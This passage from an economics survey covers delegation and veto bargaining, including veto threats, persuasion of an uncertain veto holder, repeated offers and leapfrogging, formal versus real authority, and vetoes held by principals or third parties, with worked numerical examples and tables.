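Their result gives the direction of an effect on discretion, but that effect comes from the outside option. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to the veto model, where the gap between the two ideals is 1 − *v*, so it varies with *v*, and where moving the status quo can change discretion in either direction.

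### Volunteers and fixed shifts

Hospitals often ask volunteers to choose from a few fixed shifts, and charities suggest a few amounts to donate. Volunteers and donors can decline altogether, and the menus leave out the options in between. Rene Saran studied such arrangements in *A Dynamic Optimization Approach to Delegation with an Application to Volunteer Contracts* (2024). According to *Generalized Delegation* by Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), Saran finds conditions under which the agent's choice jumps only a finite number of times as her private information changes, and computes the best menus numerically for particular utility functions.

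Kartik and colleagues compare an earlier version of Saran's paper with their own. Saran's general model covers the mixed case because it lets the principal's preferences depend on the agent's information. For a principal with linear loss whose preferences don't depend on that information, Saran gives conditions under which full delegation or a range is best, and examples in which other menus do better. These results describe the shape of the best menu, but they don't show whether closer alignment generally leads to more or less discretion.

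Amador and colleagues give conditions under which a proposed menu is the best possible, including menus that combine separate options with unbroken ranges. The principal's preferences may again depend on the agent's information, but the agent can't refuse. They also do not establish how alignment affects discretion. Their theorem can still solve some cases with a veto. If the best menu without a veto includes the status quo, giving the agent a veto changes nothing, because she could already choose that outcome. In the λ example, this happens only at λ = 1. At any lower value, the proposer would exclude the status quo if he could.

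## Does the result survive talk, persuasion and repeated offers?

In the main model, the proposer commits to a menu, the veto holder picks from it, and the bargaining ends. In practice, a president can threaten a veto before Congress votes, a lobbyist can show a legislator a study, and Congress can pass another bill after a veto. A better aligned veto holder still faces tougher terms when she can talk to the proposer or the proposer can persuade her, but when the proposer can make new offers, the result depends on what the two sides expect of each other.

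### Veto threats

Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, lets the veto holder speak before the proposer makes his one offer. She faces no penalty for what she says and isn't bound by it, and the proposer can't check whether it is true. He hasn't committed to a menu, so he makes whatever offer looks best to him after hearing her.

The veto holder has a reason to understate how much she agrees with the proposer. If he believed any ideal point she named, he would offer her twice that number, up to a limit of 1. A veto holder at 0.8 would claim to be at 0.4 to get an offer of 0.8. Every veto holder between 0 and 1 would report half her true ideal point, so the proposer would stop believing precise claims.

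Matthews finds that the veto holder can still communicate more crudely, but she can at most tell the proposer which of two groups she belongs to. In effect, she either acquiesces, and he offers his own ideal of 1, or she threatens a veto, and he offers a compromise.

For example, if the density of the veto holder's ideal *v* is 2*v* and the proposer has quadratic loss, the compromise is 0.73. Veto holders with ideals above 0.86 acquiesce, because 1 is closer to their ideal than 0.73 is. The rest threaten, and those below 0.36 veto the compromise. Nobody vetoes the offer of 1, because the proposer makes it only to veto holders whose ideals are close to 1.

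Even when anyone can make a threat without penalty, it carries some information because not everyone wants to make it. For example, a veto holder at 0.95 doesn't want to because she prefers 1 to the compromise. A buyer haggling over a price has no such reason to admit that she is keen, since every buyer prefers a lower price.

Even so, many of the threats are bluffs. In the example, two thirds come from veto holders who would have accepted 1. A veto holder at 0.8 would accept 1 if she could get nothing else, but she threatens because she prefers 0.73. The proposer knows that many threats are bluffs but compromises anyway, because he can't tell which ones.

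Each message leads to a known offer, so when she chooses what to say, she is in effect choosing from the menu {0.73, 1}. There is also always an equilibrium in which he ignores her message and makes a single offer, here 0.78. The table compares these outcomes with the best menu he could commit to.

| Procedure | What he offers | Chance of a veto | His expected loss | Her average distance from her ideal |
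|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offer, talk ignored | 0.78 | 15% | 0.193 | 0.16 |
| One offer after a message | 0.73 or 1 | 13% | 0.178 | 0.13 |
| Commitment to the best menu | 0.5 to 1 | 6% | 0.161 | 0.03 |

The menu is better than talk for both sides. Kartik and colleagues prove this more generally for cases where the best menu is a range and offering only 1 is not optimal. They also assume a condition that holds, for instance, with quadratic loss and a log-concave density. In these cases the proposer does better on average, no veto holder does worse, and some do better.

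As with a single offer, he loses more by lowering the compromise than by lowering the bottom of a range. If he lowers the compromise slightly below 0.73 after a threat, he gets less from the 61 per cent of veto holders between 0.36 and 0.86. If he offers the range from 0.73 to 1 and lowers its bottom slightly, he gets less only from the 40 per cent between 0.36 and 0.73, so he is willing to go lower.

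Some veto holders can do worse under commitment than under talk if the best menu is not a range. Suppose the proposer can commit to only two options, 1 and a compromise. In the example he would set the compromise at 0.67, because a less attractive compromise leads more veto holders to choose 1. Under talk he offers 0.73 after a threat, since he can no longer influence the choice to make one. A veto holder at 0.85 therefore prefers talk, where she gets 0.73, to the menu {0.67, 1}, from which she would choose 1.

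Better alignment still makes the proposer tougher. If *F*(*v*) = *v*ⁿ and he has quadratic loss, the compromise after a threat is 0.59 for *n* = 1, 0.73 for *n* = 2 and 0.82 for *n* = 3. The same reasoning as for the floor of a range applies to any likelihood-ratio shift towards him, provided only one compromise is consistent with equilibrium. The menus {0.59, 1} and {0.73, 1} can't be ranked by discretion, but the second has the less generous compromise.

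### Evidence of what she wants

A veto holder may have evidence that she can withhold but not fake. For example, a customer might show a salesperson her past purchases. Kartik and colleagues let her make any true statement about *v*, however precise or vague, before the salesperson decides what to show her.

In one equilibrium, every customer reveals her ideal exactly, and the salesperson makes her the toughest offer she will accept. Customers with ideals below 1/2 do no better than if they had left the shop, and those with ideals above 1/2 get product 1. The equilibrium holds because the salesperson assumes that a customer who says nothing would happily buy product 1, so he shows her only that. A customer at 0.3 who stays silent therefore walks out, which is no better for her than telling the truth and buying 0.6.

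In another equilibrium no customer reveals anything, and he shows everyone the menu that is best given his original beliefs. No customer is worse off than under full disclosure, because the menu always includes product 1 and customers can always leave. Many do strictly better, unless the menu contains only product 1.

Revealing some information can be better still. Suppose the salesperson has linear loss, and the density of *v* falls between 0 and 0.1 and rises above 0.1. Without disclosure he might show only product 1. If customers with *v* below 0.1 can prove it, he will show them every product from 0 to 0.1, because the density falls over that range. They buy exactly what they want instead of leaving, so he makes sales he would have lost, and other customers still see product 1.

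These customers gain by proving that their ideal is far from the salesperson's and lose by proving that it is close. If a customer shows that her ideal is at least 0.3, he removes every product below 0.6. If he would show the full range without any disclosure, every customer does best when nobody reveals anything.

### Persuading a veto holder who is unsure

Unlike the earlier models, *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* considers a veto holder who doesn't know what she wants. For example, a legislator may not know which tariff would suit her constituents, and the interest group that drafts the bill may also pay for a study of its effects. The proposer doesn't know the veto holder's ideal policy either, but he chooses what the study will measure and commits to publishing the result. He can make one offer, before or after the study.

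If the veto holder has quadratic loss, she accepts any positive offer up to twice her *expected* ideal. Suppose her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its average is 0, so without any information she rejects every positive offer. Suppose the study then shows only whether her ideal is above −1/3. If it is, her expected ideal is 1/3 and she accepts any positive offer up to 2/3. The table gives the results for a proposer who also has quadratic loss.

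| What they learn | What he offers | His expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 |
| She alone learns her exact ideal, and he makes one offer | 2/3 | 0.704 |
| She alone learns her exact ideal, and he offers the best menu | 0 to 1 | 0.667 |
| Both learn her exact ideal | The toughest offer she will accept | 0.583 |
| Both learn whether it is above −1/3 | 2/3, or 0 after bad news | 0.407 |

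The study in the last row is the best possible one for him. It identifies the cases where she would most dislike his proposal and doesn't distinguish among the rest. In half the cases where she accepts 2/3, her ideal is below 1/3 and she would have refused if she had known it. He could instead reveal only whether her ideal is above 0. She would then accept 1 if it is, but half the time she would learn that it is below 0, and his expected loss would be 0.5.

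The veto holder gains nothing on average, because the offer of 2/3 is twice her expected ideal. She also gets no discretion. A menu is useful to the proposer when she has private information that he can't control, but here he decides what she learns, so a single offer does as well for him as any menu.

If her ideal is certain to be positive, he should tell her nothing. His offer is always twice her expected ideal (as long as that is no more than 1), so a study would make the offer vary without raising its average, and he dislikes the variation. When her ideal can be negative, a study can raise the average, because bad news can't push the outcome below the status quo.

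Giving the veto player some information is worthwhile for the proposer only if her ideal might be far enough below the status quo relative to its average. In the uniform example with an upper end of 1, the lower end has to be below −1/3. When the lower end is −0.5, the best study reduces the proposer's expected loss only from 0.25 to 0.21, but when it is −1, the loss falls from 1 to 0.407. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* points out that persuasion matters most when the two sides are misaligned, because the power to make proposals is then worth little to the proposer without it.

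After a likelihood-ratio shift towards the proposer, he asks for more, and vetoes become rarer. He also tells the veto holder less, in the sense that he reserves bad news for more extreme cases. But when he offers a privately informed veto holder the best range of options, better alignment can make vetoes more common.

The proposer doesn't need to promise that his offer is final. The vetoer rejects it only after learning that her ideal is below the status quo, and then no other offer could benefit them both. But he must commit to the study. If he already knew her ideal and simply told her, she would have no reason to believe him, since he wants the outcome to be 1 whatever her ideal is.

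The results also depend on the veto holder's loss being quadratic. If her loss is linear, her expected ideal no longer determines what she accepts, and he may want to inform her even when her ideal is certain to be positive.

### Coming back after a veto

When President Obama vetoed a bill in July 2016, he told Congress that he would sign a version that addressed his concerns. A veto holder who expects a better offer may reject one that she prefers to the status quo. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who can make one offer per period until the veto holder accepts, but can't commit to future offers. After each veto, the status quo lasts for another period. Both sides value the future slightly less than the present.

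Keen buyers expect a seller in this position to cut his price if nobody buys, so they wait. The *Coase conjecture* is that when both sides are patient, the price falls almost immediately to the lowest amount any buyer would pay.

The proposer faces a similar temptation. Suppose he has linear loss, and the veto holder's ideal is either 0.4 or 0.75, with a 70 per cent chance of 0.75. If he could commit to a menu, he would offer {0.5, 1}. The lower type would take 0.5, the higher type, who is indifferent between the two, would take 1, and the average would be 0.85. Without commitment, he might start by offering 1. But if he expected the higher type to accept, he would infer from a veto that he faced the lower type, and would then offer 0.8. The higher type much prefers 0.8 to 1, so she would wait for it. As long as he starts high and lowers his offer after a veto, he can't get much more than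 0.8 on average.

He can avoid this by *leapfrogging*, which means starting with a low offer and then raising it. He first offers slightly less than 0.5. The lower type accepts, because she expects him to ask for 1 next. The higher type refuses, because she would rather wait a period for 1 than settle for less than 0.5 now. After the refusal he knows he faces the higher type, so he has no reason to propose less than 1. His average is close to the 0.85 he would get with commitment.

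Leapfrogging works because a veto holder with a high ideal dislikes low actions as well as very high ones. A seller can't use it because every buyer prefers to pay less. If he started with a low price, the keenest buyers would take it too.

### Which outcome should we expect?

When the veto holder's ideal can lie anywhere in a continuous range, Ali and colleagues find equilibria of both kinds. In a *skimming* equilibrium, the proposer starts with a tough offer and concedes after every veto. If the veto holder might prefer the status quo to anything he wants, and both sides are patient, the proposer's payoff approaches what he would get from full delegation. He moves down from 1 to 0 in small steps, and she accepts when he gets close to her ideal.

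Alignment then has no effect on her discretion, except through the least aligned veto holder he considers possible. Even if he thinks her ideal is very likely to be near 1, she can wait until he offers the action she wants. For example, if he knows her ideal is between 0.1 and 0.5, his offers stop at 0.2, which she accepts whatever her ideal is. If the lower limit rises to 0.2, they stop at 0.4.

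In a leapfrogging equilibrium, the proposer can get almost the same payoff as if he could commit to the best menu. Suppose that menu runs from 0.5 to 1. He first offers 0, which veto holders with ideals between 0 and 0.25 accept. He then offers 1 and lowers his offers in small steps to 0.5. He can credibly stop there because all remaining veto holders with positive ideals have ideals above 0.25, so they prefer 0.5 to the status quo. Alignment again has its usual effect. If he believed that the veto holder was better aligned, he would stop at a higher action, just as he would choose a higher floor for a menu.

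Ali and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with approximately this payoff exists if the players are patient enough, provided that a range is the best menu, the veto holder has quadratic loss and her ideal is never above 1. They also assume that some equilibrium exists, which they show under further conditions. The players must be patient because the proposer has to make many offers to imitate a range, so the loss from each delay must be small.

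The proposer can't do better than offering the best range of options, even if he can commit to a whole sequence of offers. A delay that reduces both sides' gain from an agreement by a tenth is equivalent to a lottery that gives them the agreement with 90 per cent probability and the status quo otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions, no scheme with lotteries does better than the best range, so no scheme with delays does either.

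The two equilibria can have quite different payoffs. For a proposer with quadratic loss and *F*(*v*) = *v*⁴, leapfrogging gives roughly the expected loss of the best floor, 0.047, and skimming gives roughly that of full delegation, 0.067. If he could make only one offer, he could offer 1 and have an expected loss of 0.063. Being able to make further offers therefore helps him under leapfrogging but hurts him under skimming. Ali and colleagues describe the choice between equilibria as a matter of bargaining norms, which their theory does not determine.

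When full delegation is the best menu and the veto holder might prefer the status quo, a patient proposer gets nearly his commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Otherwise, no skimming equilibrium comes close to that payoff, so he needs some form of leapfrogging to approach it.

The leapfrogging equilibrium with an opening offer of 0 seems somewhat fragile. A veto holder who accepts 0 gets only what she already had, and she would do at least as well by refusing and waiting. The proposer might also prefer to open with a higher offer, but in this construction he starts with 0 because any other opening offer would lead both sides to switch to skimming. The general existence proof doesn't rely on that threat, but it doesn't specify his exact offers.

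The model also assumes that an accepted offer is final. If agreements could be reopened, a veto holder who accepted a low offer would have revealed her preferences, and the proposer could use that information against her later. Ali and colleagues leave that case open.

The leapfrogging theory changes what we should look for in the record of real vetoes. Earlier work on Congress predicted that a bill passed again after a veto would contain concessions to the president. With leapfrogging, the second bill can be further from what the president wants than the first.

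## What changes when the principal keeps the veto?

In the veto model, the person who chooses from the menu can also refuse everything on it. In many organisations, the principal holds the veto instead. A better informed agent makes a proposal, and the principal approves or rejects it. A board of directors has this role when it reviews managers' plans, as does a person who must approve an AI system's proposed actions. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, treats the voters in Oregon's school referendums as such a principal and the school district as the agent.

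The principal could also give up his veto. He would then have to accept proposals he dislikes, but the agent might work harder and exaggerate less.

### The power to overrule

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. When a minister has no time to study the files and signs whatever his officials put in front of him, he has formal authority but they have real authority.

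In the model, a principal and an agent look for a project among several that seem alike at first. Some projects would be disastrous, so anyone who has learned nothing prefers doing nothing to picking one at random. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to him, and he expects α*B* from the agent's favourite. The agent's favourite is worth *G* to her, and she expects β*G* from the principal's. α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how *congruent* their interests are. Each also decides how hard to investigate, which sets the probability of learning what every project is worth, *E* for the principal and *e* for the agent.

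If the principal keeps formal authority, he picks his own favourite option when he is informed, and otherwise approves the agent's favourite if she has one. If the agent has formal authority, she picks her own favourite when she is informed, and otherwise follows the principal's suggestion.

| Who has formal authority | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* | *E*β*G* + (1 − *E*)*eG* |
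| Agent | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *eG* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*G* |

Each side also bears the burden of its own effort. When the principal has authority, raising *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*G* to the agent, because her research matters only if he has learned nothing. When she has authority, it is worth (1 − β*E*)*G*, which is more unless β is 1. His power to overrule her therefore weakens her initiative. It also makes him investigate more, which weakens her initiative further.

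Suppose that *B* and *G* are 1, α and β are 0.5, and effort reduces the principal's payoff by *E*² and the agent's by *e*². (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Aghion and Tirole.) If the principal keeps authority, he becomes informed with probability 0.43 and the agent with probability 0.29. If he gives it to her, these probabilities swap. His payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.30, so her extra initiative doesn't make up for his loss of control.

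The principal's existing knowledge also matters. Suppose he knows the best project from experience 60 per cent of the time, without any effort. If the agent were in charge, he would expect a payoff of 0.5 when she was informed and 0.6 when she had to ask him. He would therefore prefer her to be ignorant, so he should keep authority. Aghion and Tirole accordingly predict that firms will keep control of decisions about the activities they know best.

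The fear of being overruled can also keep the agent from sharing information. If she helps the principal learn, he is more likely to choose his own favourite, worth β*G* to her, instead of approving hers, which is worth *eG* to her on average, so she helps him only if β is greater than *e*. An agent with formal authority always gains from a better informed principal, because she turns to him only when her own research has failed.

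Formal authority in this model is more than a veto, because the principal can replace the agent's project with his own. If he could only reject her favourite project, he would have no reason to, since it is at least as good for him as no project. The agent shows less initiative because the principal can substitute his own project.

A veto alone can even strengthen the agent's incentive to do research. Aghion and Tirole consider an additional project that the agent likes, that the principal would hate, and that she can find without research. Suppose it gives her 0.6 in the example. With complete freedom, she can choose it whenever her research fails, so her probability of becoming informed drops to 0.2. If the principal can veto that project, the probability goes back up to 0.43. Like the gap in Szalay's menu, the veto removes a comfortable alternative to doing research.

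A principal can also keep formal authority and interfere less. A manager with many subordinates can't study all their projects, so each subordinate can expect to get her way more often. Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisation always leaves the manager overloaded in this sense. Alternatively, the manager can let projects start without approval and keep a power to stop them that is hard to use, as a legislature does when it can remove a president only by impeachment. He will then step in only when a lot is at stake.

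### Exaggeration under a veto

The agent in the expertise model already knows the state, so initiative is not an issue. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares three options for the principal, who can give such an agent full control, decide himself after hearing her advice, or let her decide subject to his veto. Dessein finds that full control beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto typically hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme.

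The table gives results for the uniform case with quadratic loss. If the principal vetoes a proposal, the status quo, here 0.5, stays in place. The last column repeats the best cap from Holmström's model for comparison.

| Bias *b* | His expected loss with full delegation | With advice | With a veto | With the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

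Advice does badly at a bias of 0.1 because the agent, like the veto holder in Matthews's model, is credible only if she is vague. She can credibly tell the principal only whether the state is above or below 0.3, and he then chooses 0.65 or 0.15 respectively. At a bias of 0.4 she can tell him nothing credible, so he chooses 0.5. Full delegation beats advice as long as the bias is below 0.289, which is also the standard deviation of the state.

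The veto causes a similar problem in the states where the principal likes the status quo. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.5. The agent would like 0.6, but if she proposed it, the principal would work out that the state was 0.5 and refuse, so she has to exaggerate. In one equilibrium, she proposes 0.7 whenever the state is between 0.5 and 0.7. He approves because the state is then 0.6 on average, which is as close to 0.7 as to the status quo of 0.5. When the state is between 0.7 and 0.8, she proposes 0.9, and above 0.8 she proposes her ideal.

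The veto in effect removes two ranges of options from the agent's menu, one on each side of 0.7. Such gaps never help the principal in the uniform case, so he would do better without the veto.

If the agent's bias is 0.4 and the status quo is the same, there is an equilibrium in which the principal vetoes every proposal above 0.5. The veto then caps what the agent can get approved, which helps the principal a lot when the agent is this biased.

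Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates Dessein's threshold for the uniform case. If the status quo is *q*, full delegation is better than keeping the veto for any bias up to (1 − *q*)/3, which is 1/6 when *q* is 0.5. For larger biases, the veto is better if the principal is not too risk-averse. Veto games often have several equilibria, and the comparison could depend on which one the parties play. But according to Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018) solved for the most informative equilibrium and also found that full delegation is usually better.

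### When bad proposals are common

Marino reaches the opposite ranking. In his model, the veto beats full delegation for any gap between the two parties' preferences that the model allows, provided that the veto makes the agent drop low-quality projects she would otherwise carry out and that such projects are likely enough.

A change to the uniform example shows how this can happen. Suppose the status quo is 0 and there is a 70 per cent chance that the state is exactly 0, in which case the project is worthless and the principal wants nothing done. Otherwise the state is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent's bias is 0.1, so with full discretion she would spend 0.1 even on a worthless project, and the principal's expected loss would be 0.010.

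Under a veto, the agent can't get 0.1 approved, because the principal would realise that the state was 0. In one equilibrium, the smallest positive amount he approves is 0.4. When the project is worthless, that is too much even for her, so she drops it. When the state is between 0.1 and 0.3, she inflates her request to 0.4, and above 0.3 she asks for her ideal amount. The principal's expected loss is 0.005. If the state were always uniform, the same behaviour would give him an expected loss of 0.016, more than under full delegation.

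When a project has a 70 per cent chance of being worthless, the veto is better than full delegation at every bias up to 1/3. Dessein's result favours full delegation at those same biases when the status quo is 0. The two versions of the example have the same preferences and differ only in the probability of a worthless project. Marino's model also departs from Dessein's in its preferences, but the most important assumption is how often the principal would rather do nothing while the agent would go ahead. Such cases are rare when the state is uniformly distributed.

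### Choosing what follows a refusal

Dessein takes the status quo as given, while Mylovanov lets the principal choose it in advance, as a *default*. Congress did something similar in the 2006 appropriations for the Department of Homeland Security. It provided $340 million for a visitor-tracking system but held back $160 million until its committees approved a spending plan, so a refusal would have left the department with $180 million.

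Under Mylovanov's *veto-power principle*, a principal with a veto and a suitable default can achieve any outcome that he could achieve by committing to a menu without lotteries. This is true as long as the agent's preferences meet a condition that a constant bias always satisfies.

In the uniform case with a bias of 0.2, the best menu has a cap of 0.8. The principal can reproduce it by setting the default at 0.8. The agent then proposes her ideal when it is below 0.8, and otherwise proposes 0.8. Suppose she proposes 0.5. He infers that the state is 0.3 and would prefer 0.3, but his only alternative is 0.8, so he approves. He approves every other proposal below 0.8 too, because her bias means that he always wants something even lower. If she proposes 0.9, he takes the state to be 0.8 and refuses, which gives her 0.8. She can therefore get anything up to 0.8 and nothing above it, as under the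 cap.

No other default would do this. If the default were 0.7, the principal would refuse a proposal of 0.72, because the state would be 0.52, which is closer to 0.7 than to 0.72. If the default were 0.9, an agent who wanted 0.9 would get it by making a proposal the principal was sure to refuse.

The principal doesn't have to promise to approve anything, because approving is in his interest when the time comes. What he must give up is the freedom to choose a different action after refusing. If he could answer a proposal of 0.5 by ordering 0.3, he would, and the agent would stop making honest proposals. They would then be back to advice. Mylovanov shows that, in the uniform case, the default must be the only action within the permitted range that the principal can impose himself. (The exception is an outcome in which the agent always gets her ideal, which he can also achieve by having no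 veto.)

The principle fails when the agent wants more than the principal in low states and less in high ones. In Mylovanov's example, the agent's ideal rises only from 1/4 to 3/4 as the principal's rises from 0 to 1, and the agent may choose anything between 1/3 and 2/3. If the default is 2/3, the principal will veto proposals slightly below it, because the agent makes them in high states, when the principal wants more. If the default is 1/3, the principal will veto proposals slightly above it, because the agent makes them in low states, when the principal wants less.

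An advantage of the veto is that the principal has to specify only the default, not a list of permitted actions. But the veto usually allows several equilibria, so the principal and agent also need a shared understanding of what the principal will approve. The principal also may not control the default. School boards in Oregon could not choose what happened after a failed referendum, and a board that could would be in a very different position.

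### An agent who always wants more

All these arrangements rely on the agent wanting different things in different states. A financial adviser who earns more commission on riskier products may recommend the riskiest one to every client. Her preferences are state-independent, like the proposer's in the veto model. If the principal lets her choose from a range of actions, she always picks the highest, so he learns nothing from her choice, however wide the range.

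Hu and Lei show that the principal can still learn what the agent knows by using the veto at random. In their example, a political adviser knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy would suit the country, and the two cases are equally likely. The policy maker gets 1 from the right policy, −3 from the wrong one and 0 from the status quo. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo, whichever policy is right.

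On his own, the policy maker would stay with the status quo and get 0. Suppose he instead commits to approving the mild policy whenever the agent proposes it, and the aggressive one only half the time. Either proposal is then worth 1 to her, so she has no reason to lie. If she proposes the right policy, he gets 1 when it is mild and 1/2 on average when it is aggressive, for an overall average of 3/4.

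The adviser must expect the same payoff in every state, or she would always make the more rewarding proposal. The principal therefore has to attach a risk to the actions she likes best. In principle, that risk could be a lottery over several new policies instead of a veto. In the published version of the paper, Hu and Lei prove that if he is more risk-averse than she is about everything except the status quo, he would be better off replacing any such lottery with a single policy that she values equally, which leaves the status quo as the only punishment.

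The condition on risk is essential. If the principal has linear loss and the agent has quadratic loss, the principal can get almost exactly what he wants in every state without any vetoes. He keeps the action close to his ideal on average but makes it more variable when the state is high, which hurts the agent but not him.

The 2022 version derives the best rule for a legislature that relies on a committee when the range of states is continuous. The state is uniform between 0 and 1, the legislature has quadratic loss, and its loss from the status quo is 0.2. The committee's payoff is the level of the policy, or 0 if the legislature refuses. The legislature should approve any proposal up to 0.394, approve a proposal *a* between 0.394 and 0.894 with probability 0.394/*a*, and refuse anything higher. Every proposal in the middle range then gives the committee an expected payoff of 0.394. The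 legislature's expected loss is 0.059, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the committee and chose 0.5.

This requires much more commitment than Mylovanov's veto. When the state is 0.8, the committee proposes 0.66, and the legislature has to refuse 41 per cent of the time. The legislature would lose only 0.02 by approving and loses 0.2 by refusing, so it must turn down a proposal it knows is good. If the committee expected the legislature to approve every time, it would propose 0.66 in low states too.

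### Does better alignment bring more freedom?

In Mylovanov's uniform case, the best default is the same as Holmström's cap, so it rises as the bias falls. Dessein's comparison also supports giving a less biased agent more freedom, since the principal should give up the veto altogether if the bias is small enough. Marino's result shows that this second argument fails when bad projects are common, because the veto can then be worth keeping even if the agent's bias is very small.

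In Aghion and Tirole's model, the effect of closer alignment depends on whose interests change. If α and β are equal in the earlier numerical example, the principal should give up formal authority when their common value is between 0.70 and 1, and keep it when the value is lower. But raising β alone makes delegation less attractive to him. An agent who is happier with the principal's choices makes less effort when she is in charge, while his payoff from keeping authority doesn't depend on β. With α at 0.8, keeping authority is worth 0.391 to him, and giving it to her is worth 0.398 if β is 0.8 but only 0.378 if β is 1. Aghion and Tirole find that, in general, an agent who trusts her principal more gets less authority. They find no equally clear rule for α once effort responds to who is in charge.

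In *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, Chiba and Leong (2023) study a case where a biased agent can be more honest than an unbiased one. A city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser doesn't bear the cost, and the city can veto her recommendation once it knows what that cost is. Suppose her information is right 60 per cent of the time, and the city values a successful bridge at 1 and a successful pool at 0.5. An adviser with the same values recommends the bridge even when her information favours the pool, because the city is twice as likely to approve a bridge. An adviser who values a successful pool at 2 reports honestly, because her bias offsets the city's reluctance to approve a pool. Chiba and Leong conclude that the principal's best arrangement doesn't change steadily with the agent's bias.

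In Hu and Lei's model, the agent always wants more, so alignment depends on how likely the principal is to want a high action too. If the legislature expects the state to be above 0.894 on average, it should order the action equal to that average and give the committee no discretion, because the losses from vetoes would outweigh the little it would learn. Below that level, a likelihood-ratio shift towards high states can raise or lower the point at which vetoes begin, and the old and new rules usually can't be ranked by how much discretion they give. The ally principle therefore fails in this model, and Hu and Lei note that it also fails in the model by Kartik and colleagues.

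## What changes when a third party holds the veto?

When Congress lets an agency make policy, the principal, the agent and the veto holder can be three different parties. Congress writes the limits, the agency chooses policy within them, and the president can veto the law that contains them. Congress may disagree with the agency, the president or both, and the president may or may not side with the agency. The status quo is also different, because a veto leaves the old law in force, and that law may already give the agency a lot of discretion.

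### A veto over the law

Epstein and O'Halloran expected Congress to give the executive less discretion when the two disagree, even if the president had a veto. In 2002, the political scientist Craig Volden built a model with a veto and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Wikisum's *A formal model of the politics of delegation*, a set of student notes on his article, an executive will fight to keep powers granted under unified government once an opposing party controls the legislature, especially if the executive and the bureaucracy want the same thing.

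The uniform expertise model can illustrate this, though the example is not Volden's own. The legislature's ideal action is the state *s*, the agency's is *s* + *b* and the executive's is *s* + *e*, and everyone knows *b* and *e*. An old law is in force when the legislature passes a bill with a new cap on the agency's action. The executive then signs or vetoes the bill. The agency learns the state only after that decision, and then acts within whichever law applies.

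Without a veto, the legislature would set the cap at 1 − *b*, as in Holmström's model. Suppose the old law has no cap, and the executive leans the same way as the agency but less strongly, so that *e* is between 0 and *b*. Raising a cap *c* slightly changes his expected loss at the rate

(*b* − *e*)² − (1 + *e* − *c*)².

His favourite cap is therefore 1 + 2*e* − *b*, which is higher than the legislature's. He would accept a somewhat lower one, because he also thinks the agency goes too far. Adding up his gains and losses from a cap *c*, compared with no cap, shows that he will sign any cap of at least 1 + 3*e* − 2*b*. The legislature proposes the lowest cap he will sign or its own favourite, 1 − *b*, whichever is higher.

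The table gives the resulting caps for an agency with a bias of 0.3, both when the old law had no cap and when it had a cap of 0.4.

| Executive's bias *e* | New cap if the old law had none | New cap if the old cap was 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.40 (no change) |
| −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | None (no change) | 0.70 |

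In the middle column, the agency gets more discretion as the executive moves from the legislature towards the agency. The veto starts to matter when his bias is more than a third of the agency's. If he moves in the other direction, the veto makes no difference, because he then welcomes limits on the agency.

In the right-hand column, the legislature wants to loosen a strict law, and only an executive more cautious than the legislature obstructs the change. Disagreement between the two then reduces discretion. Whether disagreement raises or lowers discretion therefore depends on which of them wants to change the old law, and in which direction.

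The gap between the executive and the agency matters separately. If the president appoints an agency head who shares his bias, so that *b* equals *e*, he likes everything the agency would do without a cap and refuses to sign any cap, even if his bias is only 0.05. He protects the agency less when it is at odds with him. With *e* at 0.1, he would block any cap if the agency's bias were also 0.1, but would sign the legislature's preferred cap if the agency's bias were 0.3.

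### Why expertise is still necessary

The veto in this example does not give the legislature a reason to grant discretion. If the agency knew no more than anyone else, everyone could predict what it would do under any law. The legislature could then write that action into the law, and the executive would be just as willing to sign it.

For example, suppose everyone knows that the state is 0.5. The executive wants 0.7, and under the old law the agency would choose 0.8. He will accept anything from 0.6 to 0.8, so the legislature orders 0.6. The legislature has made a concession to him, but the agency has no discretion.

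Discretion is worth having in the three-party model because the agency will learn the state. The veto only limits how much discretion the legislature can take away. In Kartik and colleagues' model, by contrast, the proposer offers a menu only because he is unsure what the veto holder will accept. The veto holder, whose preferences are secret, then picks from the menu. An agency that doesn't know what the president would accept can't make that choice for him. It could do so if the president directed it, but the two would then effectively be one party.

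Vetoes may also make expertise more valuable over time. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) studies laws whose effects drift as circumstances change. If passing a new law takes a large majority, a legislature that fixes a sum of money today may be unable to adjust it later, but an agency with some autonomy can. The paper finds that supermajority rules and agency autonomy, often criticised separately, can together offset the drift. A legislature that expects more vetoes in future would then have more reason to delegate now, even if it knows exactly what today's president wants.

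### A veto over what the agency does

A third party may be able to block the agency's decision rather than the law. In the United States, a White House office reviews major regulations before agencies issue them. Wiseman (2011), in *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies*, shows that both Congress and the president can gain from such a review, even when their aims differ.

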